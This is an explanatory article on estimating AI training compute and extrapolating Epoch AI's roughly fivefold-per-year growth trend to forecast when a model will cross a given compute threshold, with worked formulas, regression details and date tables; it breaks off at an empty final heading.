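# Using Epoch AI's training-compute trend to estimate when a model of a given scale will be trained

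## What is training compute, and why forecast when it will reach a given size?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an AI model. For the largest language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Forecasters extend this trend to estimate when a developer will train a model of a given scale, meaning its training compute, not its ability. Policy analysts are particularly interested in these dates because some laws attach duties to any model whose training compute exceeds a set amount.

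### Training a model

An AI model of this kind is a large collection of numbers, called parameters (or "weights"), arranged in a pattern known as the architecture. Training sets their values. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe it as a repeated exposure to data during which the parameters adapt. For a language model, the data are mostly text, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software measures how wrong the prediction was, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each calculation is simple, but training requires a huge number of them because it repeats this process for billions of parameters over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

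Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge and varied body of material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the software rewards the good ones, such as a correct proof or a reply that human raters prefer. Using the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference, and its operations do not count towards training compute.

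Developers have kept enlarging their training runs because larger runs have tended to produce better models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's prediction error on text it has not seen falls smoothly as compute rises, if the developer divides the compute well between model size and training data. On the paper's fitted curve, ten times the compute lowers the error measure by about 11 percent.

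### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 19 followed by 19 zeros. Real training runs fall well short of top speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the group's database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent of top speed as typical for large runs. At that rate, an A100 performs between about 6 × 10^19 and 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

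Nobody needs to watch the chips to arrive at a total. For language models, a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats.

The 6 in 6ND is approximately the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the computer makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an incoming value and adding the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations at each layer of the network. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer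 needs to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, makes a convenient worked example because its developers published both quantities. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so that

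C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, using a slightly more exact parameter count than the rounded 175 billion. A single A100 at top speed would need about 32 years to do the same work.

The formula omits some operations, mainly part of the "attention" step, in which the model relates each token to the others in the same passage. By an expression that Kaplan and colleagues give, the omitted part comes to about 1.4 percent of the total for a model with GPT-3's dimensions. But the omitted compute per token grows in proportion to the length of the passage. GPT-3 handled 2,048 tokens at a time, and by the same expression, a model trained throughout on passages a hundred times longer would use more compute on the omitted part than on everything the formula counts.

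Studies also differ on which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out those in the model's vocabulary table, while the later "Chinchilla" study included them (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024). The difference is negligible for a model as large as GPT-3, but the choice of parameters matters much more for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, or the estimate will be far too high. With that adjustment, the formula is still in everyday use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for example, applies it to both pretraining and later stages.

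Compute for reinforcement learning takes slightly more work to count, because the model first generates the answers it then trains on. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N FLOPs for each token the model generates and 6N for each token used to update it. If the model trains on everything it generates, the total is 8N per token. If the developer discards most of the attempts, generation can use more compute than the updates.

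This used to make little difference to the total. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, usually takes around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Since then developers have built reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these take additional resources to train. An outsider who knows only the parameter count and the number of pretraining tokens will therefore underestimate the total, by a margin that depends on numbers the developer may not have published.

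By the formula, a model with a tenth of GPT-3's parameters and ten times its training tokens would have the same training compute as GPT-3. A forecast that somebody will train a model with 10^27 FLOP by a certain date therefore does not predict how many parameters the model will have.

### Why outsiders can estimate compute

Building a model takes data, algorithms and skilled staff as well as compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the leading models. Secrecy affects compute the least of these inputs, largely because outsiders can estimate it in two independent ways. If a developer publishes the numbers of parameters and training tokens, anyone can apply the formula. If not, they can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip and the fraction of that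 speed achieved in practice. The hardware is also hard to hide, and Epoch AI follows the construction of large AI data centres through satellite images and building permits.

Heim and Koessler also describe several practical advantages of compute as a measure. It is a single number, whereas dataset quality has many dimensions and tests of ability soon go out of date. Developers plan large runs carefully because of the cost, so they can estimate the compute before training begins. A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

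The estimates are still imprecise, but a trend that spans many years and many models can tolerate large errors. When compute grows fivefold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is off by about eight months of growth. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that the exact choice of measurement method is not critical when compute grows fourfold each year. These errors matter much more in a dispute over whether one particular model is above or below a legal threshold.

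### Exponential growth, orders of magnitude and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If the largest training run today uses C₀ FLOP and that figure grows by a factor of g each year, then the largest run after t years uses C₀ × g^t. At g = 5, the largest run uses 5 times as much compute as today's after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three, and it passes 1,000 times early in the fifth year.

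The numbers quickly become unwieldy, so researchers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They convert using the base-10 logarithm, the power to which ten must be raised to produce a number. The logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so growth of 5x per year is 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by 0.699, which is 0.43 of a year, or 5.2 months. All three figures describe the same rate, and publications differ in which they favour.

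| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 24 months | 6.6 years | about 6x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 20 months | about 1,000x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months | about 3,100x |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 15 months | about 7,800x |

The top row is the pace of Moore's Law, the long-observed trend in computer chip improvement, which training compute followed until about 2010 according to Heim and Koessler. The other rows cover 4x to 6x per year, Epoch AI's 90% CI (a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value). Growing tenfold takes less than five months longer at 4x per year than at 6x. After five years, though, the largest run would be nearly eight times larger at 6x than at 4x. Near-term dates are therefore much less sensitive to the growth rate than distant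 ones.

Charts of training compute also use a logarithmic scale because of this kind of growth. In Epoch AI's data, a small image-recognition network from the University of Montreal took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train in 2010. The largest known run in Epoch AI's published summary, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a trillion times as much. On a linear chart one metre high with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3 would be less than a millimetre from the bottom, and the 2010 network would be much less than the width of an atom from it.

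On a logarithmic scale, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, and a forecaster can simply extend the line. But the scale also makes large differences look small. Doubling a value moves it up by less than a third of one step, so a model that appears to sit almost on the line may have used twice or half the compute that the trend implies.

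### Epoch AI

The trend comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on published machine-learning models. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes how the group's 2022 study, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, attracted enough attention that they founded Epoch AI to continue the work. Its database has since grown to more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

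The institute gets most of its money from donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The institute also does commissioned research for companies and governments, and its past and current partners include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as neutral on policy, and anyone can download its data and redo the calculation.

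The fivefold figure describes only the frontier, the handful of models that are the largest of their time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is what 5x per year compounds to in a little under six years. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI recommended using its estimate of recent growth, then 4x to 5x per year, as a baseline for forecasts and adjusting it for any expected bottlenecks or accelerations. A date calculated from the trend is therefore best treated as a starting estimate, before any such adjustments.

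### What a policy analyst does with a date

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy imposes duties on a model or its developer. The threshold stays fixed while the largest training runs keep growing, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts among the problems with existing rules. A threshold that no model reaches when legislators adopt it may cover the leading developers two years later, and many others after that. To predict the effect of a proposed threshold, an analyst therefore has to estimate when the first model will cross it.

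The date also determines how much time there is to prepare. Before the first model crosses the threshold, a regulator needs staff who can understand a technical report, and it needs to decide what developers must disclose and which tests they must run. Some of this work has to be done before the model is finished. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who estimates compute in advance can have strong cybersecurity in place during the training run, when a thief could already copy the parameters. A rule requiring this is of little use if the guidance on how to comply appears after the run has started.

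Drafters can use the growth rate when setting a compute threshold. At 5x per year, a threshold ten times higher delays the first crossing by about 17 months, while doubling the threshold delays it by only about five. If a legislature takes two years to amend a threshold, the largest training run will have grown 25-fold by the time the amendment passes.

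## How does Epoch AI measure the growth of training compute?

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of as many important models as it can, plots the estimates against the models' release dates and fits a line through them. The slope of the line gives the growth rate. Each step involves choices, and researchers who made different choices have reached very different growth rates. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI studied 15 systems and found that training compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than 11x per year. In 2021, Lyzhov added seven later models to their data and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of over two years since 2018.

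Epoch AI's 2022 study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 models, about three times as many as any earlier dataset, and divided their history into three periods. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. It then began to double roughly every six months as researchers took up deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, a few companies also trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend implied, starting with AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Compute for these larger models doubled about every ten months, or grew 2.3x per year, an estimate based on only 16 models.

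The study could also explain why the two earlier analyses disagreed. Both had fitted a single trend to a mixture of ordinary and exceptionally large models. Amodei and Hernandez's data covered the years when the exceptional models first appeared, so their trend was steep. Lyzhov compared the largest model of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, with the largest of 2020, GPT-3, which used only 1.5 times as much compute.

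### Estimating one model's compute

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, according to its documentation, it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data. For language models, it uses the 6ND formula. For other networks, it generally multiplies the operations in one forward pass by three, then by the number of training examples the model processes. The forward pass takes about two operations for each connection in the network. Counting connections works better than counting parameters because some networks, especially those for images, use the same parameter in many places.

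One worked example in the documentation is the Transformer, the 2017 network whose design now dominates language modelling. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token. The developers trained it for 300,000 steps with 25,000 tokens per step, so the training compute is 3 × (3.1 × 10^8) × 25,000 × 300,000, or about 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

Many developers no longer publish enough for this, so Epoch AI turns to the hardware:

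C = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Here utilisation is the fraction of top speed achieved in practice. Suppose that a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation. An H100 has a top speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 90 days is about 7.78 × 10^6 seconds, so

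C ≈ 100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Utilisation is usually the hardest of these inputs to find. With Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 percent, the same run could have used between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Actual rates vary more widely. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to estimation cites about 25 percent for GPT-3 and 56.5 percent for Google's language model LaMDA.

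The number format also matters, because a chip works faster with shorter, less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers trained their medical model for a week on a single chip but did not report the format, and Epoch AI estimates that this missing detail alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. The format is easier to guess for large corporate models, since companies have good reason to use the fastest one that works. The 2022 guide compared the two methods on a few models with enough information for both, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

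The recorded total covers pretraining, including the pretraining of any existing model the developer built on. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate field. The total leaves out the trial runs developers use to choose a model's settings, and papers seldom report those runs. It therefore measures the compute used to produce one finished model, which can be much less than the developer used for the whole project.

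### When the developer discloses nothing

If Epoch AI has no details of a model's design or hardware, it can estimate the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Epoch AI used this method in 2025 for several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

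To test the method, Epoch AI took models whose training compute was known, hid those figures, and estimated them from the models' scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% CI: 1.1 to 5.0). The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and about a third too low for the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family.

These errors could be larger for newer models. As training methods improve, a newer model can match an older one's score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the newer model's compute. Epoch AI reduced this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering. Its mid-2025 list therefore had no compute figures for OpenAI's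 o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these models could not be included in a regression, although Epoch AI believed that each had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Estimates for the biggest models can also change a lot. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more than tripled, from 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the same list to 2.1 × 10^26 in a later table from Epoch AI. The estimate for xAI's Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26.

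Epoch AI attaches a confidence grade to each record. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% CIs:

| Grade | True value within a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Published figures, or a calculation with only utilisation assumed |
| Likely | 10 | Some important details missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

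The grade reflects the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a record can have a poor grade even when its compute figure is good. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because information about its hardware and training time comes from second-hand reports. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is higher than the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released more than two years later.

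### Which models are in the data

The trend studies use notable models, a selection from the larger database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the part of the documentation that sets out the criteria, requires at least one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- over a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
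- comparable historical importance or, at the staff's discretion, comparable notability.

The criteria have changed over time. The 2024 study, for example, required only 1,000 citations and had no rule about cost.

The notable models in Epoch AI's database differ enormously in training compute. Swift, a robotics model released at the end of August 2023, took 5.3 × 10^16 FLOP to train. The language model Falcon-180B, released a week later, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70 million times as much. Because the range is so wide, the average for any year depends heavily on how many small models the database happens to include.

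Gaps in the data distort the measured growth rate when the share of missing models changes over time. If the database missed the same share of small models in every period, the whole trend line would be too high, but its slope would be correct. Epoch AI's 2022 study notes that obscure papers from decades ago are harder to find than recent ones. If the recent data contain more small models for this reason alone, growth will look slower than it was. The cost rule makes growth look faster, because it admits expensive recent models but hardly any from 2010, when training was cheap.

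The 2022 study lists other biases. The data overrepresent academic publications, work in English and models the researchers considered important, and underrepresent closed commercial systems. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. A study that uses only the largest models avoids most of the problems with small ones, but secrecy affects it more because commercial developers build most of the largest models.

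### Fitting the line

The regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

where t is the release date in years. The fit chooses a and b to make the squared vertical distances between the models and the line as small as possible in total. The yearly growth rate is then 10^b.

The 2022 and 2024 studies used a method called the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the slope. A computer draws a random sample from the list of models, in which some models appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the line again. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the slopes form the 90% CI. The 2022 study used a 95 percent interval instead, and for that study Epoch AI also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

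Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out across a large dataset, but an error that grows over time biases the estimated growth rate. Suppose that Epoch AI's estimates were exact in 2020 but drifted upward until they were double the true values in 2025. True growth of 5x per year would then appear as 5.7x, and the bootstrap would not reveal the error. The move from published figures to benchmark scores and second-hand reports could cause such a drift in either direction.

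A more recent Epoch AI regression on 428 notable models since 2010 found that training compute grew 4.7x per year (90% CI: 4.3 to 5.2), although the accompanying summary still gives 4.4x. The interval is narrow because the data cover hundreds of models over 15 years. However, the fitted line accounts for only 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so it is a poor guide to the compute of any one model.

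### How the choice of models changes the answer

Epoch AI's 2024 study had 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, against 98 for the same starting year in the 2022 study. It fitted the regression to several groups:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Running top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9 to 5.7 |
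| Running top 10, after the slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1 to 7.3 |

(The study labels the last interval as 90 percent in its main text and 80 percent in its summary of results.)

The running top 10 contains every model that was among the ten largest known models on the day of its release. A model stays in the group after larger ones overtake it, so the group includes models from every year. Any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gives a similar growth rate since 2010, between about 5.2x and 5.4x per year.

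The definition of the frontier matters much more. In 2022, Epoch AI counted a model as large-scale if its compute exceeded the average for models of about the same date by 0.76 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x per year instead of 5.3x. Epoch AI now prefers the running top 10 because outliers and small models affect it less. Under the old rule, adding a batch of small models to the database would lower the average and could cause a middling model to be counted as large-scale.

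Training compute for one group of models can temporarily grow faster than the frontier, as it did for language models. In 2017, they used much less training compute than the largest models in other fields. As developers turned to them, the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5x per year, until the largest reached the overall frontier around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, the largest language models were the frontier, and their growth slowed to about 5x per year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5x trend would have mistaken this catch-up period for a lasting trend.

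The study also shows that a slowdown among notable models could be well under way before this kind of analysis detected it. For notable models released after February 2022, when the data for the earlier study ended, it estimated growth of 4.4x per year, with a 90% CI of 1.5x to 11.8x. With only a little over two years of data, the regression could not show whether growth had slowed sharply or sped up.

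### The slowdown after 2018 and the AlphaGo models

To find out whether growth at the frontier had changed, Epoch AI fitted lines of different shapes to the running top 10. A simple fit has one slope throughout. A kinked fit changes slope at a date chosen to suit the data, but the two parts meet. A discontinuous fit can also jump up or down at that date. A more flexible line always matches the data at least as well, so Epoch AI compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises every extra parameter. A lower BIC is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten as very strong evidence for the fit with the lower score.

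The comparison depends on two models from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained them largely by having them play simulated games, which accounted for most of their training compute. At the time of the 2024 study, Epoch AI put both above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times any earlier model. Epoch AI ran the analysis with and without them:

| Fit to the running top 10 | Recent growth without the two models | BIC | Recent growth with them | BIC |
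|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5.3x | 222.4 | 5.3x | 239.3 |
| Kinked | 4.2x | 201.5 | 3.3x | 201.4 |
| Discontinuous | 4.8x | 203.2 | 4.4x | 195.1 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because the two columns use different data. In both columns, the simple fit does clearly worse than the lines that allow a change around 2018. Epoch AI also tried a hyperbolic curve, in which growth keeps accelerating, and it did worse than all three.

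The two AlphaGo models barely affect the simple fit, but including them in the kinked fit lowers its estimate of recent growth from 4.2x to 3.3x per year. Both came out just before the 2018 break and used far more compute than other models of the time, so they pull the line up at the break, making it steeper before 2018 and flatter afterwards. A discontinuous fit is less sensitive to them because it can drop at the break. Epoch AI preferred the kinked fit without the two models, which gives the higher estimate, arguing that game-playing systems trained in this way are not typical of modern machine learning. That argument is reasonable for a forecast about language models.

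This problem may no longer exist. Epoch AI's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, both at least 150 times lower than before. At those values, neither model would stand out from others of its time, and including them would no longer flatten the line.

The evidence for the slowdown is fairly good. The kinked fit did better than the simple one in every bootstrap sample, and in 2023 Lohn also found slower growth after about 2017, using Epoch AI's data but a different definition of the frontier. But the kinked fit predicts only slightly better. When Epoch AI fitted both lines to nine tenths of the models and predicted the rest, the average squared error was 0.51 for the kinked fit and 0.53 for the simple one. The kink matters more to a forecaster, who has to extend the line beyond the data. After five years, growth of 5.3x per year leads to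 a training run about three times larger than growth of 4.2x per year does.

Epoch AI offers an explanation for the change, which it presents as plausible but unconfirmed. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly with modest clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

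### From "4-5x" to 5x

For notable models as a whole, the simple fit was as good as any other. It showed training compute growing 4.1x per year, close to the 4.2x for recent frontier models. The rate for top language models was 5.0x. For the largest models of individual companies, Epoch AI found rates of 5.3x for OpenAI, 4.9x for Google DeepMind and 7.1x for Meta, all with wide intervals. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at similar rates also gave figures close to the estimated compute of later models that set compute records. Epoch AI therefore summarised recent growth as 4x to 5x per year.

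The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups overlap. GPT-4, for instance, is a notable model, a frontier model, a language model and one of OpenAI's largest, so an error in its compute estimate affects all four results. The 4-5x range also covers only the central estimates, and growth for top language models might be as high as 7x per year, according to the study. But the range does not depend on any single decision about outliers or break dates. Epoch AI also found in a later analysis that training compute for the running top 10 models had grown by 4.2x per year since 2018, with similar results for the top 5 and top 15, which supports the lower end of the range.

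Epoch AI's dashboard gives a current headline growth rate of 5x per year since 2020 (90% CI: 4x to 6x), fitted only to language models that were among the top five by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) shows how such a figure is calculated. It takes the models in the database whose domain includes language, keeps those in the top five at release, and drops those from before 2020. The remaining 42 models show growth of 4.8x per year (90% CI: 4.1x to 5.6x). The fitted line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute, compared with 60 percent for all notable models.

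The change from "4-5x" to 5x is therefore not evidence that growth has accelerated. The newer figure covers only language models since 2020, and "frontier" now means the top five of them, whereas in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* it means the top ten models of any kind. The starting date may also raise the rate slightly, because language models were still catching up in early 2020. According to the figures in Epoch AI's table of notable models, Microsoft's Turing-NLG ranked fifth among language models when it came out that February, with about a twentieth of the compute that GPT-3 used three months later.

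The top-five figure is the most relevant of these rates for forecasting the largest language models. It measures how fast the whole group has grown. The fitted line runs through the middle of the group, so the largest model at any given time will usually be above the line.

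## How is the growth rate turned into a date?

A forecaster starts from an anchor, which is a model whose release date is known and whose training compute has been estimated. Extrapolating from the anchor at the growth rate gives the crossing date, which is the expected date of the first model above a target amount of compute.

If the anchor took C₀ FLOP to train and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the largest run after t years takes C₀ × g^t. The crossing comes when this equals the target, T. Dividing both sides by C₀ leaves g^t = T / C₀, and taking logarithms gives t × ln(g) = ln(T / C₀). Therefore

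crossing date = anchor date + ln(T / C₀) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, although any other base gives the same answer.

Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, can serve as the anchor. Its training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A target of 10^28 FLOP is 20 times larger, and ln(20) is 3.00. At 5x per year, ln(g) is 1.61, so the wait is 3.00 / 1.61 = 1.86 years and the crossing date is in May 2027. At 4x per year, ln(g) is 1.39 and the wait is 2.16 years, which gives September 2027.

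| Target (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | At 4x per year | At 5x per year | At 6x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | January 2026 | December 2025 | November 2025 |
| 10^28 | 20 | September 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 10^29 | 200 | May 2029 | October 2028 | June 2028 |

### How far each input moves the date

If the anchor's compute is wrong by a factor of k, the date is wrong by ln(k) / ln(g) years, no matter how far off the target is. An error of a factor of two shifts every date by one doubling time, or 5.2 months at 5x per year. The trend reaches the target later if the anchor used less compute than estimated, and earlier if it used more. A "speculative" estimate could be off by a factor of 31, which would shift the date by more than two years.

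Grok 4's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 246 million H100-hours (one H100 chip running for one hour), based on details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI scaled it up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At the H100's top speed in the 16-bit format, that many hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP implies 57 percent utilisation. The typical range is 30 to 50 percent, though the higher figure would be easier to explain if xAI did some of the training in a faster 8-bit format. At 40 percent utilisation, Grok 4's total would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the estimated date for a 10^28 FLOP model, assuming 5x growth per year, would move from May to August 2027.

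Revisions to past estimates would have had similar effects. Epoch AI more than tripled its training-compute estimate for GPT-4.5, which would have moved any forecast that was anchored on that model and assumed 5x annual growth almost nine months earlier. The cut to Grok 3's estimate would have delayed forecasts anchored on that model by two months.

An error in the anchor's date shifts the estimated date by the same amount. The error is negligible for a recent, well-publicised model, but Epoch AI enters 1 July when it knows only the year of release, so some dates in its database could be six months out.

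The growth rate matters more when the target is further from the anchor. Between 4x and 6x per year, the crossing dates in the table differ by about six weeks for 10^27 FLOP, six months for 10^28 and ten months for 10^29. For targets less than about 74 times the anchor's compute, a factor-of-two error in that compute shifts the date by more than the choice between 4x and 5x growth does. With Grok 4 as the anchor, this applies to targets below about 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

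### The record model or the fitted line

The anchor can be the record model, meaning the largest so far, or a point on the regression line. Epoch AI used a record model in its 2024 study, which extrapolated from GPT-3. Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, a chart built on Epoch AI's database, follows the record alone. It plots the running maximum, which stays flat until a larger model appears and then jumps. The resulting date therefore depends on which jump the forecaster starts from. With the compute figures in Epoch AI's table of notable models, successive records give these dates for 10^28 FLOP:

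| Anchor | Release | Compute (FLOP) | 10^28 at 4x | 10^28 at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | November 2027 | November 2026 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | March 2028 | May 2027 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | August 2027 | January 2027 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | October 2027 | March 2027 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | July 2027 | March 2027 |
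| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

At a given growth rate, the choice among these anchors moves the date by up to about eight months. The growth rate matters less with a recent anchor because there is less growth left to extrapolate. Growth rates of 4x and 5x give dates a year apart when the forecast starts from GPT-3, but less than four months apart when it starts from Grok 4.

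Starting from a record model has the disadvantage of making the whole forecast depend on a single compute estimate. That estimate is more likely than most to be too high, because overestimating a model's compute can make it appear to hold the record. The regression line depends much less on any one model. To use it, the forecaster solves its equation, log₁₀ T = a + b × t, for t.

The line, however, gives the date when a typical frontier model reaches the target, and the largest model should already have passed it by then. In Epoch AI's table, the five largest language models at the time of Grok 4's release had a geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the line was roughly there, a typical frontier model would reach 10^28 FLOP in about February 2028 at 5x per year, nine months after the largest model does.

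To estimate when the first model will reach the target, a forecaster can combine the two methods by taking the trend line and adding the usual gap between it and the record model. This uses all the data. Using the record model alone is quicker, and is good enough if its compute is well documented. The trend line is better for estimating when most leading developers will have passed the target.

### When the record stands for a year

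In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. The 5x curve from Grok 4 would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A forecaster could keep the original anchor date, which puts a 10^28 FLOP run in May 2027, or start the curve again from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2026. The second option delays the 10^28 FLOP run to about May 2028 and makes every other date in the first table a year later too.

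The original date makes sense if developers have trained larger models without disclosing them, or if they are about to catch up with the old curve. Restarting makes sense if growth at the frontier paused. Some recent evidence supports a pause. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. These include models that advanced the frontier of ability, so at least one leading developer was making progress without record-sized runs. However, some of the 2026 models may have taken more, and the statement covers only one company.

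Restarting at 5x also assumes the pause won't be repeated. From GPT-3 to the release of Grok 4, the record grew by an average of 4.2x per year. If no larger model appeared by July 2026, the average through that month falls to 3.3x, and a forecast restarted then at 3.3x doesn't reach 10^28 FLOP until the end of 2028. An average between two records depends heavily on its endpoints, so 3.3x is a weak estimate of future growth, but a forecaster who restarts the trend still needs a reason to keep using 5x.

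### From a date to a range

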